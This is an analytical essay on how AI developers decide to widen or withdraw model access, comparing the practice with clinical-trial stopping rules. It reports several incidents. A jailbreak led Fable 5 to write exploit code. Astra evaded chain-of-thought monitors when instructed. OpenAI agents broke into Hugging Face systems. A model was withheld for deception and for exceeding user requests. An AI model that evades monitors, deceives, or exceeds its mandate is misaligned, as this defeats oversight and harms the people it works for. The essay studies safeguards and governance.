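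The directive gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried produced the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that a general standard of withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding would stop every developer from releasing anything.

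Anthropic is right that a rule that halts access after one narrow jailbreak will eventually halt every model, if every model has one, as the company believes. This halt may still have been justified, because a single report can be enough when it points to a larger problem. Six cases were enough to pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but the agencies published the cases and their reasoning, so doctors could judge both. The public account of the Fable 5 finding comes mainly from Anthropic, which lost sales because of the halt.

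### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

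Anthropic did not say how many attempts the 99% figure was based on. A developer needs to see a classifier block about 300 attempts in a row to be 95% confident that it blocks at least 99%. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says, however, that the little information that does get through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also covers only one known method, so it gives little evidence about methods discovered later.

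The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5's users then get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests are blocked, but the number could be large even if the classifier is rarely wrong. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 is a real attempt to use the reported method, and the classifier blocks one harmless request in 1,000. It would then block about 100 harmless requests for every attempt it stopped.

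No published threshold existed for halting or restoring access. Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that developers have none for deciding which findings are most urgent. It proposed a standard after restoring access.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

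| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level results, or a large saving of experts' time |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One method works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | The model does most of the work |
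| Discoverability | How easily can attackers learn the method? | The method is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. In this, the scale resembles a non-binding futility rule. An assessor who raises scores too readily will cause false alarms but can't hide a dangerous finding.

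An assessor who wants a low score can still get one by starting low, especially on the first axis. If, as Anthropic said of the Amazon finding, other models could do everything Fable 5 had done, the capability gain would presumably be zero and the level CJS-0. Someone who thought the method might also unlock more dangerous behaviour would score it higher. The scale would have clarified what the two sides disagreed about in June, but not settled it.

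A jailbreak's score on the first axis also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would score highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single flaw, but it also means that a jailbreak is rated less severe when a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the total danger has risen.

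A developer could build a stopping rule on the severity scale, but neither of Anthropic's announcements names a level at which the company would withdraw a model or not widen access. The firmest commitment covers the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for this class as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

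A stopping rule would also need to specify a number of findings and a period. Suppose a developer tolerated an average of one CJS-3 finding a month and halted access after three in a month. The chance of a false halt would be about 8% each month. If the developer then offered rewards for jailbreaks and twice as many people went looking, the average could rise to two a month and the chance of a halt to 32%, with no change in the model. Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks when it published the scale, so this problem would arise immediately.

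### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI published definitions of dangerous cyber capability well before it needed them. Its policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model is High if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

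OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its safeguards at each later launch. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI later compared with its next model, was still rated High.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. Without confirming that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI paused any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security controls.

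By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra its first Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model solved every task in one public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra may have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second test from 20 more recently published ones. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

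OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations got it first, and that paying customers and developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow. It therefore staged access by use as well as by user, but it gave no number of sessions or incidents that would determine when the next group got access.

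### How OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, reaching the Critical level determines which safeguards a model needs, but whether OpenAI may release it depends on whether those safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. The same standard applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, is made up of OpenAI leaders, unlike a trial's monitoring board. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decision.

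Most of the evidence that OpenAI published for Astra's safeguards compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when testers used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding systems when given very hard tasks | 56% of tests | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in about 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

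In the first row, the share of requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, so people would have to make nearly five times as many such requests for the same number to succeed. OpenAI also has classifiers behind those refusals. But Astra can do more damage than its predecessor with each successful request, so a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower total risk. OpenAI published no pass mark for any of the three tests, so a result of 85% might also have been enough.

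OpenAI based the test in the second row on an incident that summer in which its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like the replays after the July pause, the test covers a kind of failure the engineers already knew about. A result of "none" is stronger evidence when more tests are run, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information there, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that the tests were artificial and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. Still, an access stage that relies on these monitors may look safer than it is.

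OpenAI's most precise rule that summer, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), applied inside the company. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

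This works like a harm boundary of one incident, with a time limit and a presumption in favour of stopping. Such a low boundary is practical because a false alarm only delays one activity. The monitors can pause or stop a single task for a customer, but OpenAI has announced no equivalent rule for withdrawing the model from everyone.

### Two decisions to hold

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too prone to deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

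The decision shows that a company can restrain itself without a numerical rule, at some commercial cost. It also shows how little outsiders can check. The main developers publish thresholds for three risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research), but not for deception. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

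Anthropic announced its own pause on general releases on November 30. The pause was meant to let safety measures keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI development had become fast enough to need slowing down and proposed legislation to do it.

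Anthropic gave no measurable condition for resuming. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei wrote that the pause would last until the company had improved its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei did not define that standard, which could be a share of jailbreaks blocked, a limit on false alarms, or the judgement of the people who run the tests.

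The numbers in the announcement are lengths of time. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones. Anyone can verify that two weeks have passed, but that doesn't show that a safeguard works.

Amodei calls the measures voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise. The company has also given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators may be able to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough, but without a published standard they would have to set their own.

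### The decisions compared

| Decision | Main evidence | Threshold published beforehand | Decided by | Stated condition for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing expanded, June | Flaws that partners found | None for adding partners | Anthropic | None |
| Fable 5 released, June | Thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks | "Highly robust safeguards" | Anthropic | None |
| Fable 5 withdrawn, June | One reported jailbreak | None | US government | None at the time |
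| Fable 5 restored, July | Over 99% of attempts blocked | None | US government, then Anthropic | None |
| GPT-6 Astra released, September | Comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | OpenAI | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | Alignment tests | None for deception | OpenAI | Meeting "the bar" |
| Anthropic's general releases paused, November | Performance of misuse classifiers | None | Anthropic | Better classifiers |

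Both holds have at least a vague condition for ending them, but none of the decisions to widen access has a condition for withdrawing it. In a drug trial, the board would ask to see the equivalent condition, the harm boundary, before anything else. None of the thresholds in the table is a number, although a developer could still have numerical limits in its general safety policy.

### What safety frameworks commit developers to

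Twelve AI companies have published such policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unreasonable standard does not fully explain the low scores.

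The researchers' ideal comes close to a stopping rule. A company would first state the highest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable safeguard requirements that take effect when those signs appear. If the safeguards didn't meet the requirements, the company would pause.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating the risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final say. The assessment covers only companies' written frameworks, so a company might behave better than its framework, as OpenAI arguably did with GPT-6.1.

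The frameworks state conditions for stopping more often than numerical limits. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight (cited in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). The paper also compares three leading developers' cyber thresholds word for word, and none contains a numerical limit. The table adds the two more specific texts from 2026.

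| Text | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Definitions of High and Critical capability | Whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A trigger when a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm is severe |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | No cyber threshold | When cyber capability requires safeguards |
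| Anthropic's draft severity scale | A minimum level for each jailbreak | What to do at each level |
| OpenAI's rule for internal alarms | A 30-minute limit before a pause | Whether an alarm is false |

The third row is surprising because all of Anthropic's access decisions in the first half of the table above concerned cyber risk. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that cyber capabilities might need a threshold but that the right one was unclear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category, so Anthropic was stricter than its policy required when it restricted Mythos Preview two months later.

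Companies can also change their thresholds. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI made that change more than a year before it assessed Astra, so the change was not a response to Astra's results. In August 2026, during that assessment, the company announced that it would revise the framework again to cover training and deployment together.

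Newer documents add detail but don't change who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the company's practices for California's law and the EU code, alongside the older framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which teaches a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI is still writing these rules and regards the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as a long-term goal.

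The law may even discourage precise thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to halt at eight incidents than a promise to take "appropriate" action. The fine is small for companies of this size, but a proven violation might be a serious embarrassment.

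### Could the thresholds be numerical?

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*). They then subtract the harm that attackers would have done without AI. Another factor, *s*, adjusts for who has access. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, lower for vetted users and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

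The factor *s* makes the method useful for staged access. Suppose a publicly available model would lead to 10,000 additional attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of success and an average cost of $4 million. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.05 × $4 million, or $2 billion a year. If access for vetted users carries a tenth of the risk, the expected harm falls to $200 million. A developer with a limit of $1 billion could give the model to vetted users but not to the public. The limit comes from California and New York law, which count damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, though California's figure applies to a single incident, not a year's total.

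The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance of success were 2% instead of 5%, public release would add only $800 million and pass. Nobody can measure that chance precisely before release, and incident data might not settle it afterwards. One estimate of annual cybercrime damage is $500 billion, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central figure, far too small to detect in the total.

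Anterola and colleagues describe all their values as illustrative and say the calculation does not determine whether to release a model. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to propose any number. A developer would still gain by publishing its inputs, because a critic could dispute the 5% more easily than whether a risk is "sufficiently" small. To decide whether to halt, the developer would need a quantity it can measure during the stage, such as serious incidents per session.

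## Whether pre-commitment resists the bias

None of the 2026 access decisions used a numerical threshold, so they can't show whether one would have helped. The case for fixing thresholds in advance rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The developer fixes the rule before it sees the data.
2. People who want a particular result can't shape the data that go into the rule.
3. The rule covers the harms that occur.
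4. The developer follows the rule.

If all four premises hold, nobody can use a lucky month or a convenient subgroup to justify a decision they already wanted. The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in its premises.

### Fixing the rule before the data

Before an access stage begins, a developer already has test results and the record of its earlier models, so it can choose a threshold it expects to pass. For example, it could set the harm boundary for the 30,000-session stage at 20 serious incidents instead of eight. It would then halt a model with four times the tolerable rate only 2% of the time, and it would still have fixed its rule in advance.

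A developer can pre-commit to a bad rule. But if it publishes the boundary and its error rates before the stage begins, critics can see the 2% figure while there is still time to object.

Outsiders also need to be able to trust the date of a pre-commitment. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that classifies 1,213 AI incidents, placed its procedure for settling the classifications in a public registry, time-stamped and under embargo, before applying it to the whole collection. A developer that fears attackers would exploit a published threshold could register the threshold under embargo in the same way.

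A fix in the middle of a stage is harder to handle, because the developer wrote the rule for the model as it was before the fix. Suppose the developer changes the model halfway through the 30,000 sessions, restarts the count and keeps the boundary of eight. If the true rate is four times the tolerable one and the fix does nothing, the chance of a halt falls from 91% to 45%. With a boundary of five for each half, the chance is 92%, but the chance of wrongly halting a model at the tolerable rate is 3.7%, compared with 1.2% under the original rule. So restarting the count is acceptable if the developer lowers the boundary to match the shorter period. Only sessions after the change should count towards widening access.

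*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for agents that modify themselves. The developer freezes the changed version, tests it offline, and then gives it limited traffic and permissions. The change becomes permanent only if it meets criteria set beforehand; otherwise the developer restores the old version. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends recalibrating monitoring thresholds after major changes. That makes sense for the score at which a monitor raises an alarm, but the tolerable rate should stay the same, because fixing the model doesn't make its users more willing to accept harm.

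### Keeping interested people away from the count

Someone must judge whether a deleted file was a serious incident or a minor one, and that person may know that a launch depends on the answer. When incidents are rare, one such judgment can decide the outcome. The 30,000-session stage justifies wider access only if it has no serious incidents, so a model at exactly the tolerable rate has a 5% chance of passing. If staff can downgrade one incident to minor, the chance rises to 20%, and if they can downgrade two, it rises to 42%. The harm boundary is less sensitive to downgrading. Two downgraded incidents reduce the chance of halting a model at four times the tolerable rate from 91% to 76%.

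This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Each downgrade may be defensible, but the bias comes from searching harder for reasons to downgrade an incident than to upgrade one.

A detailed definition leaves less room for judgement but still leaves some, so the developer should also change who classifies the incidents. Reviewers outside the release team could do it without knowing how many incidents have already occurred. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a trial's monitoring board may check how often the doctors at each site agree with a central review of the same events. A developer could publish a similar comparison, which would show, for example, whether the release team had downgraded half of its incidents when outside reviewers downgraded only a tenth of them.

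The developer could instead count every doubtful case as serious, but this would hold back acceptable models more often. If a stage produces one doubtful case on average, the chance of a false halt for a model at the tolerable rate rises from 1.2% to 5%, and a model with a third of that rate passes 14% of the time instead of 37%.

For incident data, this premise is the most likely to fail. Even perfect reviewers can't classify incidents that nobody reports, and the developer usually runs the monitors that would find them.

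### Harms that no threshold names

Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) accept in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that no set of stopping rules can cover every circumstance. Suppose a model begins persuading users to hand over other people's passwords, but the developer's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention this. The developer would then record no serious incidents for that stage.

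The plan can't name such a harm in advance, but it can name a person who can halt access because of it and set a deadline for that person's decision. The FDA's E20 draft suggests something similar for a trial that will drop one of two doses partway through. The researchers may plan to keep the more effective dose, then find that the two work equally well and that the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The draft advises them to state beforehand that they might depart from the rule and to outline what could lead them to do so.

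A single catastrophic incident is easier to plan for. Withdrawing a model over one ordinary serious incident would usually be an overreaction, but the developer can set a separate tolerable rate for catastrophes, such as one in 10 million sessions. At that rate, the chance of even one in a stage of 30,000 sessions is 0.3%. Eight ordinary serious incidents have a 1.2% chance of occurring at their own tolerable rate, so one catastrophe is stronger evidence against the model. Withdrawing the model after one catastrophe is therefore consistent with the rest of the plan.

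### Following the rule when a competitor releases a model

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with more flexible responses. Part of the reason, according to an executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

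A developer can reasonably worry that pausing may send its users to a less careful company. But a competitor's launch is not evidence of how often the developer's own model does harm. It can only change how much harm the developer will tolerate, and the developer can set the size of that change in the plan in advance.

Suppose the tolerable rate doubles to two in 10,000 once a comparable model is on general release. The 30,000-session stage could then justify wider access with one incident instead of none, and a model at the old tolerable rate would pass 20% of the time instead of 5%. Everyone could see how much extra risk the developer was accepting to keep up with competitors. But if every developer adopts such a clause, one careless launch loosens the limits for all of them.

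Whoever decides whether a competitor's release qualifies as a reason to change the plan should not know the incident count. In clinical trials, the FDA advises that the sponsor or steering committee should make any changes prompted by outside news, because the monitoring board has seen the interim results.

Developers can also change the rule itself. All twelve safety policies covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provide for updates. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025.

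### Error rates, estimates and honesty

A stopping rule fixed in advance might limit how often the developer decides wrongly, make its estimate of the incident rate more accurate, or keep the developer honest. Pre-commitment does not provide these separate benefits equally.

Pre-commitment can control the error rate if the developer fixes the length of the stage, the number of looks and the number of fresh starts in advance. Reviewers must also classify incidents without knowing the count, the developer must know roughly what share of incidents it detects, and sessions must be close to independent. Under these conditions, a model at the tolerable rate has about a 5% chance of passing. That is much lower than the error rate from widening access after the first good month, which was about 32% within six months in the opening example.

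Pre-commitment does not remove early-stopping bias from the estimate. If a stage passes because it had no incidents, its observed incident rate is zero, whether the developer set the threshold a year earlier or that morning. Bassler and colleagues likewise concluded that the exaggeration of treatment effects in trials stopped early did not depend on whether the trial had a formal stopping rule.

The developer can, however, decide in advance how to correct and report the estimate. The E20 draft asks researchers to plan a corrected estimate before the trial. If the trial stops early for benefit, they should report both the interim result and the result that includes later data. A developer could publish its incident count on the day it widens access and again a month later.

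Whether pre-commitment keeps the process honest depends on whether outsiders can see departures from the plan. Psychologists have tried pre-registration on a large scale, with mixed results. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related ones that were not. The pre-registered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects, though they more often calculated the sample size they needed. Researchers chose whether to pre-register, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-registration. Undisclosed departures from the plan are one possible explanation for these results, and *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) notes that such departures allow selective reporting to continue.

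AI companies' policies have a similar problem. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, found that a commitment to delete model weights had disappeared from Anthropic's policy. The company had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but had not mentioned that one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with openly abandoning commitments instead of silently breaking them later. A general announcement seems much better than silence, but readers still have to compare the two versions to learn which commitments were removed.

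*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a bowel cancer trial, includes numerical limits for stopping after the first 80 patients. The steering committee may reject the monitoring board's advice, but it must tell the ethics committee when it does.

### A pre-registered decision about a monitor

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) applied pre-registration to a deployment decision. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents that writes daily digests and analyses. Sometimes the system turns an internal error into fluent, false text, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on captured error pages. Wu built a monitor to catch this, in which five fixed rules scan the text. If one fires, a language model examines the text and must quote the evidence word for word.

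At first the monitor ran silently, reporting its verdicts without any effect on the system. Wu had to decide when to let it lower quality scores and send alerts to a person. Before reading the data from the silent period, Wu registered three criteria, all of which had to hold:

- No systematic pattern of false alarms remained unfixed.
- The monitor had made at least one confirmed detection, or had gone through a clean window with no alarms.
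- The cost was sustainable, with almost no calls to the language model on quiet days.

The monitor's first run, the day before the silent period began, produced a systematic false alarm about repeated star ratings, which Wu fixed the same day. The next 26 days passed without an alarm. The monitor met the second criterion only through this alarm-free period, and Wu switched it on.

Wu also registered a plan for analysing what followed. It required any defects found in the plan to be recorded in appended amendments, and it did not allow a quiet period to count as success. The plan covered 14 days. Wu had usable data for 12 of them, and the monitor raised no alarms on those days. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was therefore zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined. By October, another 56 days had passed without an alarm. Wu declined to add them to the analysis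 because the plan required a new cutoff date to be set before anyone read new data.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about when the analysis plan was frozen. Wu writes several times that this happened before the 12-day window opened, but dates the plan 31 July, five days after the first day with the monitor switched on, and describes that date only as before anyone read the window's data. That is a weaker guarantee, especially as an audit had already examined the monitor on its first day. The discrepancy probably made no difference to the result, which was zero, but it shows why a registry's time stamp is better than an author's account.

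### What a clean window proves

Twenty-six days without an alarm are evidence that false alarms are uncommon, though the upper 95% confidence bound on their rate is still 11% of days. They are not evidence that the monitor can detect anything, because a disconnected monitor would also have met all three criteria.

This nearly happened. Before turning the monitor on, Wu discovered that the program launching it never loaded the setting that turns it on. On the first day with the setting on, the monitor's verdicts still could not affect the scores because the code added them too late. Wu documents ten silent failures of the monitor itself and discloses that an early draft listed only eight.

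Tests on past cases suggest how much the monitor could miss. It caught all six known failures in its test set but none of four new kinds. Of 24 past incidents in the wider system, 16 had left nothing in the text for it to read. In late September, Wu found that two programs had saved 327 empty notes while reporting success. The fault had lasted about five months, including all of both quiet periods.

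The clean-window criterion was still defensible for Wu's decision, because the main risk of switching on the monitor was too many false alarms, and one setting would turn the monitor off again. A developer deciding whether to widen access has the opposite problem, because a monitor that fails to detect dangerous behavior makes a dangerous model look safe.

A clean stage should therefore count only if the monitors have shown that they can detect incidents. The developer could simulate 29 incidents to test this. If the monitors catch all 29, the developer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of incidents of that kind, though they may still miss new kinds.

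### The case for discretion

Trial statisticians developed these boundaries, but monitoring boards usually treat them as guidelines. The CAST trial's board continued the trial after a result that would have crossed its planned boundary for harm. Futility criteria "serve as guidelines" under the E20 draft. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, includes an example in which the trial may continue after crossing its boundary for benefit.

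Boards have good reasons for wanting this freedom. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* describes what counts as definitive evidence as "inherently subjective". Tyson and colleagues warn that wrongly judging a good treatment harmful can hurt large numbers of future patients. *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* reports interviews with members of boards overseeing trials in newborn intensive care. One member said that nine trials in ten are straightforward and the tenth is difficult.

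Stelling and colleagues want AI companies to have as little discretion as reasonably possible when the time comes to decide. They criticise a framework that calls for a review before deployment but does not make clear that a failed review will stop deployment.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. A trial's board is independent of the company that stands to profit, whereas the leaders of an AI developer usually see the data, make the decision and benefit from the launch. Trial practice is therefore a reason to give discretion to independent people, but little reason to give a company discretion over its own launch.

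Even an independent board may have to explain why it disregarded a stopping guideline. *Multi-centre, randomised, open-label, blinded endpoint assessed, trial of corticosteroids plus intravenous immunoglobulin*, the protocol for a trial with a Haybittle–Peto rule, requires a record of the reasons whenever this happens.

### One-way overrides

A developer can keep some discretion by allowing overrides in only one direction. Authorised staff may halt access at any time, for any reason they record, but nobody may widen it before the data meet the threshold. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the protocol for a UK trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, comes close to this. The trial may stop for safety at any time, without any statistical criterion.

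One-way overrides can't raise the chance of wrongly widening access. Access still widens only after a stage meets the threshold, so an override can only prevent it from widening. The chance stays at or below 5% even if the overrides are erratic.

If nervous staff halt one stage in ten for reasons unrelated to safety, a model with a third of the tolerable rate passes the 77,500-session stage 67% of the time instead of 74%. Each of these halts takes a useful model away from existing users and makes others wait longer for it.

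Overrides also create a loophole. A developer with seven incidents could halt voluntarily, announce an improvement and begin a new stage with a count of zero. This would look cautious from outside, but the developer would have avoided the stopping boundary. A voluntary halt after any serious incident should therefore use up one of the fresh starts that the plan allows. The plan also needs a condition for restoring access, or the developer could reopen it at any time after a voluntary halt.

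The ban on early widening is hardest to defend in an emergency, such as when attackers are exploiting a flaw and more defenders need the model immediately. The plan could allow a small emergency reserve, such as 3,000 sessions for named organisations. Even if serious incidents occurred at four times the tolerable rate, these sessions would add only about 1.2 on average. The reserve is an exception to the one-way rule, but its fixed cap limits the damage if the developer misuses it.

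### What a written plan needs

Trial protocols and board charters provide much of the template for a pre-committed stopping rule. Tyson and colleagues observe that protocols usually give the number of interim looks and the method for controlling false positives, but seldom specify what balance of benefit and harm would justify stopping. The FDA wants a board's charter to cover who belongs to it, when it can call extra meetings, how many members must be present and who sees which data. The MRC Biostatistics Unit, commenting on the E20 draft, suggested that researchers also show how departing from the rules would affect a design's performance.

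For the stage of 77,500 sessions, a plan might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Who would gain from wider access, and why that justifies the tolerable rate |
| Model and safeguards | Exact versions, and which changes require a new count |
| Users and exposure | Named groups of users; sessions with a maximum length |
| Serious incident | A definition with examples, including near misses, and a separate list of catastrophic events |
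| Tolerable rate | One serious incident in 10,000 sessions, and any change if a competitor releases a similar model |
| Widening threshold | At most three incidents, judged once, two weeks after the last session |
| Harm boundary | The eighth incident in the first 30,000 sessions, the fifteenth overall, or one catastrophic event |
| Futility rule | Consider stopping if there are three incidents by halfway (non-binding) |
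| Test of the monitors | They catch all of 29 staged incidents |
| Fresh starts | One at most, and only with a new safeguard |
| Classification | Reviewers outside the release team, who don't know the count |
| Decision | A named group with no stake in the launch; one person always on call who can halt access |
| Overrides | Halt at any time, with written reasons; no early widening beyond the emergency reserve |
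| Restoring access | The evidence required after a halt, and who judges it |
| Reporting | The count and its upper bound on the day of the decision, and again a month later |
| Registration | A time-stamped public registry, with every change appended and explained |

If incidents occur at the tolerable rate, the two numerical harm boundaries together have at most about a 2.5% chance of causing a false halt. The fresh start raises the chance of wrongly widening access from 5% to just under 10%, so a developer that wants to stay at 5% needs a stricter threshold for both attempts. The plan should also state that it is most likely to fail because reviewers wrongly downgrade an incident. If they do this once, a model at the tolerable rate has an 11.5% chance of passing a single attempt.
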